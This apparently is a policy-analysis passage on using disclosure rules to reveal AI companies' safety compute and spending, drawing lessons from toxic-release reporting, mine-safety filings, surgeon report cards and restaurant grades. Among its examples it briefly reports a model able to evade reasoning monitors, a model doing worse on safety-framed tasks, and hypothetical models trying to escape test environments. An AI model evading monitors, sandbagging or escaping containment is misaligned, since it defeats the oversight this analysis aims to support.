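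Even a real 27 percent fall in the weight of releases could overstate the fall in danger, because some chemicals do much more harm per pound than others. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen would report a 90 percent reduction. Cohen gives the example of a company that releases a little of a cancer-causing chemical and a lot of one that damages the ozone layer. If a disclosure programme covered only the carcinogen, the company might focus on reducing that and postpone work on the bigger problem.

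The national total also hides large differences between plants. Among roughly 11,000 plants that reported in both 1991 and 1997, about 58 percent reduced their releases and 42 percent increased them. In 1999, 50 of about 21,000 facilities accounted for 31 percent of all releases. Decisions at a few dozen plants can therefore change the national trend.

Much of the more recent decline in toxic releases had causes other than publicity. Releases fell by 24 percent between 2005 and 2015, according to the EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2015* (2017). The agency attributed the decrease mainly to power companies, which burned less coal and installed pollution controls. The EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2018* (2020) reports a fall of only 9 percent between 2007 and 2018, but 34 percent if metal mines are left out. Cheap natural gas and clean-air rules explain much of the change at power stations.

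Studies of greenhouse gas reporting give a better idea of how much publishing pollution figures can reduce pollution. Tomar (2021) found that emissions fell by 7.9 percent after an American rule made thousands of industrial facilities report their greenhouse gases from 2010, apparently because managers could compare their plants with others. Downar and colleagues (2021) found that British companies covered by a similar rule cut emissions by 14 to 18 percent more than companies it did not cover. These effects are substantial but well below 45 percent.

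The Toxics Release Inventory probably did lead some companies to pollute less. Share prices fell when the figures came out, which suggests that investors cared about them. But the 45 percent decline almost certainly overstates the effect of disclosure, because some of the reported reduction may not have been real and other laws were also pushing companies to pollute less.

### Mine citations in financial reports

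An explosion at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine, killed 29 miners in April 2010. According to State of the Planet, a news site at Columbia University, inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous 18 months. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, was already publishing such citations on its website, but this had not made the mine safe.

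A senator from West Virginia responded by adding a provision, which became section 1503, to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress was drafting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, summarises the section's two requirements in *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). Companies that operate mines and file reports with the SEC must disclose certain violations, citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a Form 8-K, the form companies use to tell investors about important events between regular reports, when MSHA issues certain serious orders. One of these is an imminent danger order, which requires the company to withdraw miners from a dangerous area until it has dealt with the hazard.

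Compliance Week reported that the SEC's detailed rules took effect in January 2012 and apply to large and small companies. Companies had already been filing under the Act before then. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that companies must give separate figures for each mine, so they can't hide one mine's bad record in a good average. But a mine operator does not have to include citations issued to independent contractors working at its mine. A company could therefore improve the record in its filings by hiring a contractor for the most dangerous jobs.

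Section 1503 is useful to researchers because it added almost no new information. If safety improved after companies put the citations in their financial reports, it could not have been because the public learned something secret.

### Fewer citations and injuries

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not, such as private firms. MSHA inspects both, so the researchers had similar safety records for each group. They measured how much more safety changed at the SEC filers' mines than at the others after the disclosures began.

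Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the mines covered by section 1503, relative to other mines. Productivity also fell, by 0.9 percent. The drop makes the safety improvement more believable, because companies that had merely found a way to report fewer problems would have had no obvious reason to produce less coal.

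Citations and reported injuries also have different weaknesses as measures of safety. Inspectors issue the citations, so a mine cannot lower the number by withholding information, although it might learn to fix what inspectors notice most easily. Mines report injuries to MSHA themselves and could conceal some. But section 1503 requires companies to tell investors only about deaths, not lesser injuries, so hiding a lesser injury would not make a company's financial report look better. Both measures fell by similar amounts, which is what one would expect if the mines had become safer.

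### Why repeating public facts had an effect

Investors seem to have paid more attention to mine-safety records once the records appeared in SEC filings, where investors normally looked. Christensen and colleagues call these filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". To use MSHA's website, an investor would have had to know it existed, find out which mines a company owned and make sense of the records. A company's filing groups its mines under a name investors know.

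Mutual funds' ownership of a company's shares fell more than twice as much when the company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. Managers of socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly. Share prices typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more when the order appeared on both the form and the website, an extra loss of $14 million for a company worth $1 billion.

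The disclosures reached people other than shareholders. Brokers and investment banks accounted for about half of the downloads of mine-safety 8-K filings, and news organisations for about a quarter. Newspapers covered certain citations much more than before, and safety came up slightly more often when executives discussed their results with analysts. Senior executives probably learned more too, because the number of citations, already available on MSHA's website, now appeared every quarter in reports they had to approve.

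Fung, Graham and Weil had argued that disclosure works best when it becomes part of decisions people already make, and section 1503 fits that well. Mine-safety information reached investors in documents they already read before deciding whether to buy or sell, so they did not have to develop a new interest in mine safety or learn to use a new database.

### Limits of the mine study

The main difficulty is that section 1503 followed the explosion at Upper Big Branch, the worst American coal-mining disaster in decades. Listed companies may have reacted more strongly than private ones to the explosion itself, particularly because the mine's owner, Massey Energy, was listed. Their directors could have demanded better safety even without the law. MSHA also increased its inspections of troubled mines that year. If listed companies owned more of those mines, the inspections could explain some of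 the improvement that the study attributes to disclosure.

The comparison group could also have changed. If private mines gained business from listed competitors that were slowing down to work more safely, they might have hurried and had more accidents. The difference between the groups would then exaggerate how much safety improved overall. Christensen and colleagues measured the fall in productivity only relative to mines that did not have to report, so that fall could be exaggerated too.

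Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, accepted that the study gave evidence of a real effect on mine safety but questioned how far its results would generalise. They were more interested in when and where SEC filings help information reach people. Mining is a special case because the information already existed in a form that companies could copy into a report and investors could understand. A filing might attract much less attention if its figures were harder to interpret.

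A small later study, *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* (Awuah-Offei, 2020), compared one mining company's share price with a competitor's when the company published its regular safety disclosures, and found no significant difference. The result is preliminary and comes from a single company. The disclosures were also part of quarterly and annual reports, which contain many other figures and cover events that are weeks or months old. Investors might ignore a table of old citations but react to an urgent notice that inspectors had ordered miners out. If so, prompt notices of serious events may matter more than routine totals.

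### What AI safety spending lacks

Neither mandate requires a company to disclose what it spends on safety. If a mining company spent heavily on equipment that protected nobody, its injuries and citations would show that the money had been wasted. If an AI company doubled its safety spending, outsiders would have no comparable count of harm with which to judge whether its models had become safer. Publishing counts of harm can cause problems, as report cards on surgeons have done, but the counts at least measure something close to what lawmakers want to change.

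Mines and factories also undergo outside checks. Federal law requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year. The EPA's monitors measure the air whether or not factories report honestly, which let de Marchi and Hamilton check the reductions that factories reported. An AI company decides for itself which of its research counts as safety work, and no outside monitor can measure how much alignment research it does.

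The third difference is that a bad record can lead directly to penalties. MSHA can fine a mine and close part of it, and environmental agencies can prosecute polluters. If Cohen's doubts about reputation are justified, and shares fall after bad safety news mainly because investors expect fines, clean-up costs or lost production, a report of low safety spending would not have the same effect, because no law makes low spending an offence.

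Section 1503 is a closer precedent for disclosing AI incidents than for disclosing AI safety spending. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. Lawmakers could require listed companies to report the same incidents to investors on Form 8-K, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's prospectus has already shown that a securities filing can reveal a fact about AI safety when that fact matters to investors.

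A company's incident count would depend heavily on how hard it looked for incidents. Suppose the models at two companies each try to break out of their test environments ten times in a year. If one company's monitoring catches eight attempts and the other's catches two, the more careful company will report four times as many incidents. Mining companies have less control over their citation counts because government inspectors look for the violations. An AI disclosure rule would need independent evaluators with similar access, or it could punish the companies with the best monitoring.

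Companies would also object, with some reason, that detailed reports help their competitors. An official at one company told Cohen that he had used public information on emissions and permits to reconstruct his own company's production process to within a few percentage points. A detailed breakdown of an AI company's compute might likewise reveal what it was working on. Incident reports and broad spending categories would reveal less.

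Congress would probably have to write any such requirement into law, as it did for mines. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), proposed in May 2026, would repeal the agency's climate disclosure rules. In announcing the proposal, the SEC (2026) said that disclosure duties should avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Section 1503 had that effect on mining companies, as its supporters wanted. The SEC is therefore unlikely to create a similar rule for AI companies on its own.

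## A proposal to log, classify and audit AI companies' compute

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen published a detailed plan for using AI companies' own records to show how the companies divide their compute, which no outside monitor can measure. Companies would log every computing job, sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them.

They mainly aim to cap capabilities research, not to raise safety spending, but the same records would also show how much compute goes to safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

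### From chip records to a published figure

The company would start with a database that accounts for all the compute it uses. Each entry would give the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the entry would also name the person responsible, identify the code and data, and link to any other jobs or AI agents it started. If an AI agent ran an experiment on its own, an auditor could then trace the experiment to whoever launched the agent. For customer use, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text later went into training. An entry for a monitoring system would show which jobs the system covered.

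The company would next convert its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio affects the reported safety share if safety researchers use different chips from everyone else. Suppose they use 60,000 hours on H100s, while other researchers use 300,000 hours on a newer chip. If the company counts each new chip as two H100s, the safety share is 9.1 percent. If it counts each as three, the share is about 6 percent. Both ratios could be defensible, since a chip may be twice as fast at one kind of calculation and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios. A regulator could go further and set the ratios itself. That would help make accounting consistent across companies and countries, which is one of the aims of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

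AI systems and people would then classify the jobs together, and the company would estimate how much compute sat idle because chips were broken, new or held in reserve. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps train models | 2% |
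| Idle | 7% |

If all the other research is about safety, the company's safety share is 4 parts in 68, or 5.9 percent of research compute, close to the 6 percent Anthropic published for one week in July. Counting the misuse classifiers as both safety and research compute raises the share to 8 parts in 72, or 11.1 percent. As a share of all the company's compute, safety is 4 percent without the classifiers and 8 percent with them. A company that published only one of these percentages could choose the most flattering, but readers of the whole table can calculate all four.

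Dean and Larsen also show the company after a slowdown. Capabilities research falls to 19 percent of its compute and other research rises to 11 percent, so other research makes up almost 37 percent of research compute. That would exceed the one-third target that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set, if compute were used as a proxy for budgets. Most of the rise in that share comes from the cut in capabilities research. If the company had raised other research to 11 percent and left capabilities research at 64 percent, the share would have reached only about 15 percent.

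Each report would also explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research. The company would draw them at random, in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 percent of the compute classified outside capabilities research really belonged under capabilities, 30 draws would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise from the company's description that the project was misclassified.

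### When in doubt, count it as capabilities

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they cannot define the category precisely. Westover and Sheffield published a fuller definition on the same day. They wanted limits on the work it covers to slow AI progress. They also wanted a definition that would hold up when companies reframed their projects and that reasonable experts could apply consistently.

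They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three aims. They chose a narrower definition so that companies could use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They still count work as capabilities when its classification is in doubt, and care little how the definition treats work that uses hardly any compute.

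Three projects show how these principles might apply:

- A company trains its model to admit when it does not know something. The model becomes less likely to mislead people and also becomes a better product, so the training counts as capabilities research.
- Researchers study a model's internal workings to find signs of deception. Their methods might also help engineers understand why training goes wrong. If experts could not rule that out, the project would probably count as capabilities research too.
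- A team tests a finished model to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Testing alone does not improve the model, so it would probably count as other research. If the company later used the test results to train a more capable model, the answer could change months after the company had published its report.

A safety share under this definition would be a low estimate, like Anthropic's, which also leaves out mixed-purpose work. It would be hard to inflate, but it could distort a company's choice of work. Training models to be honest might protect people more than anything in the "other research" category, yet a company that moved compute into such training would lower its published share.

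Ignoring small projects also works better for capping capabilities than for counting safety work. Fifty safety projects that each used 0.04 percent of the company's compute would together use 2 percent, half as much as all the other research in the example. An auditor could safely ignore them when enforcing a cap, but would need to count them when checking the share of compute used for safety.

The "other research" category can also overstate safety spending. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions for narrow product development and narrow safety activities, counting both as work outside capabilities. If half of the example company's other research went into product features, its actual safety share would be 2.9 percent. They suggest dropping either exception if it proves too hard to apply. A rule about safety spending would need to separate product development from safety work.

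### What an auditor would have to find

Lifland, who had proposed the same kind of report a week earlier, says the auditor has to check both that the company uses its visible compute as it says and that it has no hidden compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It notes that inspectors can measure computing resources by their speed, their memory and the connections between devices, but these measurements don't show what a job was for.

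An AI company needs accurate records of which jobs are running on which chips, much as a nursing home needs an accurate payroll. But it doesn't need to label those jobs as safety or capabilities work, so it would do that mainly for the report.

Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will leave compute out of their reports or misclassify capabilities research. Both can happen without an outright lie, because managers under pressure to meet a target tend to settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Executives might also lie, or employees might mislead them. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company is not omitting compute or misclassifying capabilities research, which would make it harder to excuse a convenient omission as a matter of interpretation.

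They would first put the reports in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move them as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with serious liability. They expect this to make companies check their own reports, because chief executives and directors would want to be sure they were not signing something false. Mine safety improved after violations appeared in financial reports, which gives this expectation some support.

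Even so, Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that more thorough auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent despite those incentives. That figure is an estimate for a system that had not been built when they published it.

An error of that size would matter much more for a safety share than for a cap on capabilities research. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, the example company could report 58 percent for capabilities research instead of 64, and 10 percent for other research instead of 4. The capabilities figure would be about a tenth too low, while the safety share would appear to be nearly 15 percent of research compute, two and a half times its true level. The actual error might be smaller, because a company that only had to publish its figures would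 have less reason to cheat than one whose research the law had capped.

### Confidential reports to a regulator

Lifland considers public release desirable but less necessary than verification. An auditor or regulator could enforce a cap without publishing anything. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes confidential reports on how far AI systems have taken over a developer's research and how well people still oversee it. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of any material change. The filings would centre on figures that an auditor can check, so lawmakers could easily add a breakdown of compute.

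The plan covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would publish only an annual report combining their information, which would hide nearly everything a reader might use about safety shares. Five companies with shares of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26 percent would average 8 percent, and nobody outside the government would know that four of them were well below that. A recruit could not compare two employers, and a journalist could not ask the company at 2 percent why its share was so low.

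A regulator could still act on the figures if it had the power. In ARI's plan, the government would set binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, penalise companies that fell short and, in an emergency, halt dangerous work for up to 72 hours without going to court. Its staff would examine each developer's safety practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. An examiner who saw a company's testing team lose half its compute could ask whether the company was still following its framework. Without such powers, confidential filing would probably achieve very little, because it would remove public pressure without replacing it.

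Confidential reports could contain more than public ones, because a company might be willing to tell an examiner things it would be much less willing to tell its competitors, such as how many requests for compute its safety teams had made and how many it had refused.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and can see some of its internal records. METR's study of AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research shows how much the public sees under this arrangement.

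A small team spent 11 weeks on the study, from mid-August to late October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team therefore saw some of the material that an audit of safety resources would need, though its access was restricted. METR depends on donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and the means to run them (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

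METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

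The public therefore has METR's judgement, a partial description of what is missing and some weaker evidence. That evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI improving itself in a repeating cycle), reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the published one, and wants Congress to see the whole report. Readers who do not already trust METR have little reason to be satisfied with what it has published.

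Yet METR also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

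An evaluator could do the same for the share of compute a company uses for safety. If the company announced that "up to 10 percent" of its research compute went to safety, and its internal estimate was 4 percent with an upper limit of 10, the evaluator could call the announcement misleading without describing any of the company's projects.

OpenAI has accepted outside evaluators on tighter terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. None of the four is assigned to check how OpenAI divides its compute. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Its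 full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

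This restriction would have mattered in the Superalignment case. An evaluator who heard from employees, as Kahn did, that requests for compute had been refused would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, which a mandatory log of requests could supply. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

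Many researchers think these arrangements are too weak. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism that the programme fell far short of that. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can narrow what they see. A law could set the minimum access in advance, as laws do for mine inspectors.

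### Trade secrets and cost

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some details of their compute secret. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that details of compute allocation could expose a company's research strategy or reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model comes out. Rivals that saw a company shift compute towards its own research might also speed up theirs, in which case the disclosure rule would have encouraged a race.

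A report every two weeks would make this problem worse. If capabilities research rose from 50 to 64 percent of a company's compute between two reports, competitors could guess that a large training run had begun. An annual average would hide the start of the run, but it would also hide any cut in safety testing before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only broad summaries, delaying sensitive details, or giving them to regulators and outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements.

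The project descriptions that Dean and Larsen propose would cover only work outside capabilities research, which limits what they would reveal. Some would still need careful wording, because a precise account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection.

The log would create privacy and security risks. It would include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where the company had agreed not to keep their data, so auditors would need strict limits on what they could read. It would also point to the code and data behind every experiment, so a thief could use it to find the company's best research.

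The labour cost looks small for a leading developer. If a company ran 10,000 research jobs in two weeks and people checked 5 percent of the AI system's classifications, they would review 500 jobs. At 15 minutes each, this would take 125 hours, less than two full-time employees work in two weeks. A team of 20 auditors costing $10 million a year would add 0.1 percent to a research budget of $10 billion. It would add 2 percent to a budget of $500 million, which is a reason to exempt smaller companies or require less frequent audits.

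Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Dean and Larsen's schedule calls for a report every two weeks, so every developer would have produced five in the 11 weeks METR spent on one question at one company. Permanent examiners could keep up more easily than a new team for each investigation. They could check the figures every two weeks, while the company published quarterly totals after a delay of a few months. The delay would matter little to a researcher choosing an employer, but it would keep competitors from learning about a training run until much later.

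## Whether more safety spending and staff would make AI safer

Even an audited rise in a company's safety share from 6 to 12 percent would not show whether its models had become less dangerous. That depends on what the extra compute, money and staff achieve, and there is little direct evidence on this.

### What more resources could buy

Some safety research needs a lot of compute. A method that detects deception in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it on large models, using chips that could have served customers or trained the next model. One person familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

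Deadlines are another reason to think resources matter. If a company releases a model every three months but its testers need six months to examine one properly, the testers will always be behind. Twice as many testers with twice as many chips might keep up.

However, one team's shortage does not prove that every safety team would do much better with more resources. Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Some projects lack a good idea or an experienced researcher, and a company can't quickly get either by spending more. Extra resources would also help less if researchers had already run the most promising experiments.

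### A model of compute and catastrophe

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much adding safety compute might help under particular assumptions. The model follows one company for 18 months as it goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, a catastrophe means people permanently lose control of AI.

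The danger grows as the company's AI becomes more capable, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces it:

danger in a given month = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−knowledge)

knowledge gained each month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

If the company devotes 5 percent of all its compute to safety, it learns enough about every eight months to halve the danger at any given level of capability. At 14.8 percent, this takes about six months. Nearly tripling the safety compute speeds up learning by only 36 percent because half of the learning at 5 percent needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

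In Gan's main example, the extra safety compute comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers, who can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of their service over the 18 months.

| Policy | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| More safety research throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
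| Much more at first, then the original share | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, then less in steps | 50% | falls to 5% | rises to 45% | 51% |

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the policy in the last row reduces it to 14 percent.

These percentages are calculated from assumed values, not measured ones. Gan assumed the starting shares and took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that greater caution could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated that caution as a 12-month pause and chose the 0.086 to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so its results can't be evidence for that.

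Different assumptions can make the benefit much smaller or even reverse it. If nine-tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, nearly tripling the safety compute would speed up learning by only 7 percent. If safety research taught the company nothing, shifting compute from capabilities research to safety research would increase the danger, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning how to make that level safer. This last case is extreme, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the quality of the research.

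The model is more useful for showing how a published safety share could mislead readers. In the third row, the company devotes about a quarter of its compute to safety for roughly the first year, then returns to 5 percent. Readers of its reports would see safety's share fall by four-fifths as its models became most dangerous, yet the company would face a lower risk than one that kept the share at 14.8 percent. What the company learns early protects it for longer, and customers lose less when compute goes to safety early because the models are not yet as useful. But this assumes that findings about early models still apply to much stronger ones, which may not be true.

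The benefit also depends on where the compute comes from. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and in the main example this reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers. It also delays better models and the compute customers would gain once the research was finished. Gan finds the better source depends partly on how much of a company's compute already goes to research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from capabilities research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be low enough to make customers the better source.

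### Why the extra resources might achieve little

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. A company under pressure to report more safety work would prefer projects that also improve its products.

Gan imagined a regulator who must fix the three shares without knowing how safety research works. In the ten versions of the model where safety research did not advance capabilities, the regulator's choice was at most 0.15 percentage points riskier than the best available. Where it did, the choice could be 5.9 points riskier, because the regulator had overestimated how much customers would lose from safety research and could have required more of it. When safety research was also unproductive and its findings applied poorly to stronger models, the same policy left a 98 percent chance of catastrophe. A breakdown showing how much safety work also advances capabilities could therefore be more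 useful than the total.

Good safety research may also fail to change what a company releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could evade systems that monitor its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, was "deeply worried" that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, according to the newsletter Transformer.

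That decision may have been reasonable. OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Findings do sometimes affect decisions, as Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that its safety measures could keep pace. But a company could double its testing budget and still release every model on schedule, and no one could tell from its safety spending whether managers had acted on the results.

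Headcount is becoming a worse guide to effort as AI does more of the research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not mean proportionally more research, and Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. Safety research that took 100 people in 2024 would take 50 at twice the speed and 13 at eight times the speed.

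A stable headcount can hide a decline in safety's share of a company's research output. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 other researchers. AI doubles the output of the 900 but raises the safety team's output by only 50 percent, perhaps because its results are harder to check. Safety researchers are still 10 percent of the research staff, but they now produce less than 8 percent of the output.

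Counting the compute that AI researchers use would not solve this, because the same amount of compute can produce different amounts of research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research. A company using such a model could report a large increase in safety compute but get much less research from it than readers would expect.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

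Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to publish outcomes instead, as they did with mine injuries and toxic releases. But people can also improve outcome figures in harmful ways, most famously in heart surgery.

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away sicker patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1 percent die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10 percent die. The overall death rate is 2.8 percent. If the surgeon turns away the sicker patients, it falls to 1 percent, although no operation has gone any better. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a surgeon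 can see signs of risk that do not appear in the data.

In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients for bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether patients had suffered as a result. The researchers studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals admit nearly everyone who survives the start of a heart attack, so surgeons could not choose who was in this group. The researchers compared changes in this group in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

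After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were 4 to 5 percent less ill, judging by their earlier hospital use, than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. Heart-attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. More of them had bypass surgery, but the entire increase was among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Sicker patients' chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

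When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attributed this to surgeons choosing healthier patients, though the published figures would have looked like success.

One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, where care may have been better. The data covered no more than the first four years, and the researchers said the long-term effects could be good. A later study by Chen and Meinecke found that public report cards led to both patient selection and better care, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012).

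AI companies could respond to a published incident rate by avoiding difficult uses. A company might stop allowing its models to be used in hospitals or to defend computer networks, where mistakes are more serious, but still allow uses such as writing advertisements. Lawmakers would sometimes want this, since a model that is not reliable enough for a hospital should not be used in one. But hospitals might then turn to a less careful company, and total harm could rise even as the first company's incident rate fell.

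### Restaurant grades and food poisoning

Restaurant grades are harder for a business to game in this way, because a restaurant cannot easily choose customers who are less likely to get sick. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that grades reduced food poisoning in Los Angeles County. They compared the county's hospital admissions for food poisoning from 1995 to 1999 with admissions in the rest of California and with those for other digestive illnesses.

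Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed cases. They found that the fall had begun several years before grading began, as the region's salmonella outbreak subsided. Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had the same pattern. Investigators traced the outbreak mainly to one large egg farm.

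| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties and found about the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its policy. The model also relied on the assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When the researchers corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect disappeared.

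Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in the rest of Southern California too. The outbreak is a better explanation, because cases in Orange County had already fallen by a fifth between 1995 and 1997, before any restaurant in Los Angeles had to post a grade, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefits had spread.

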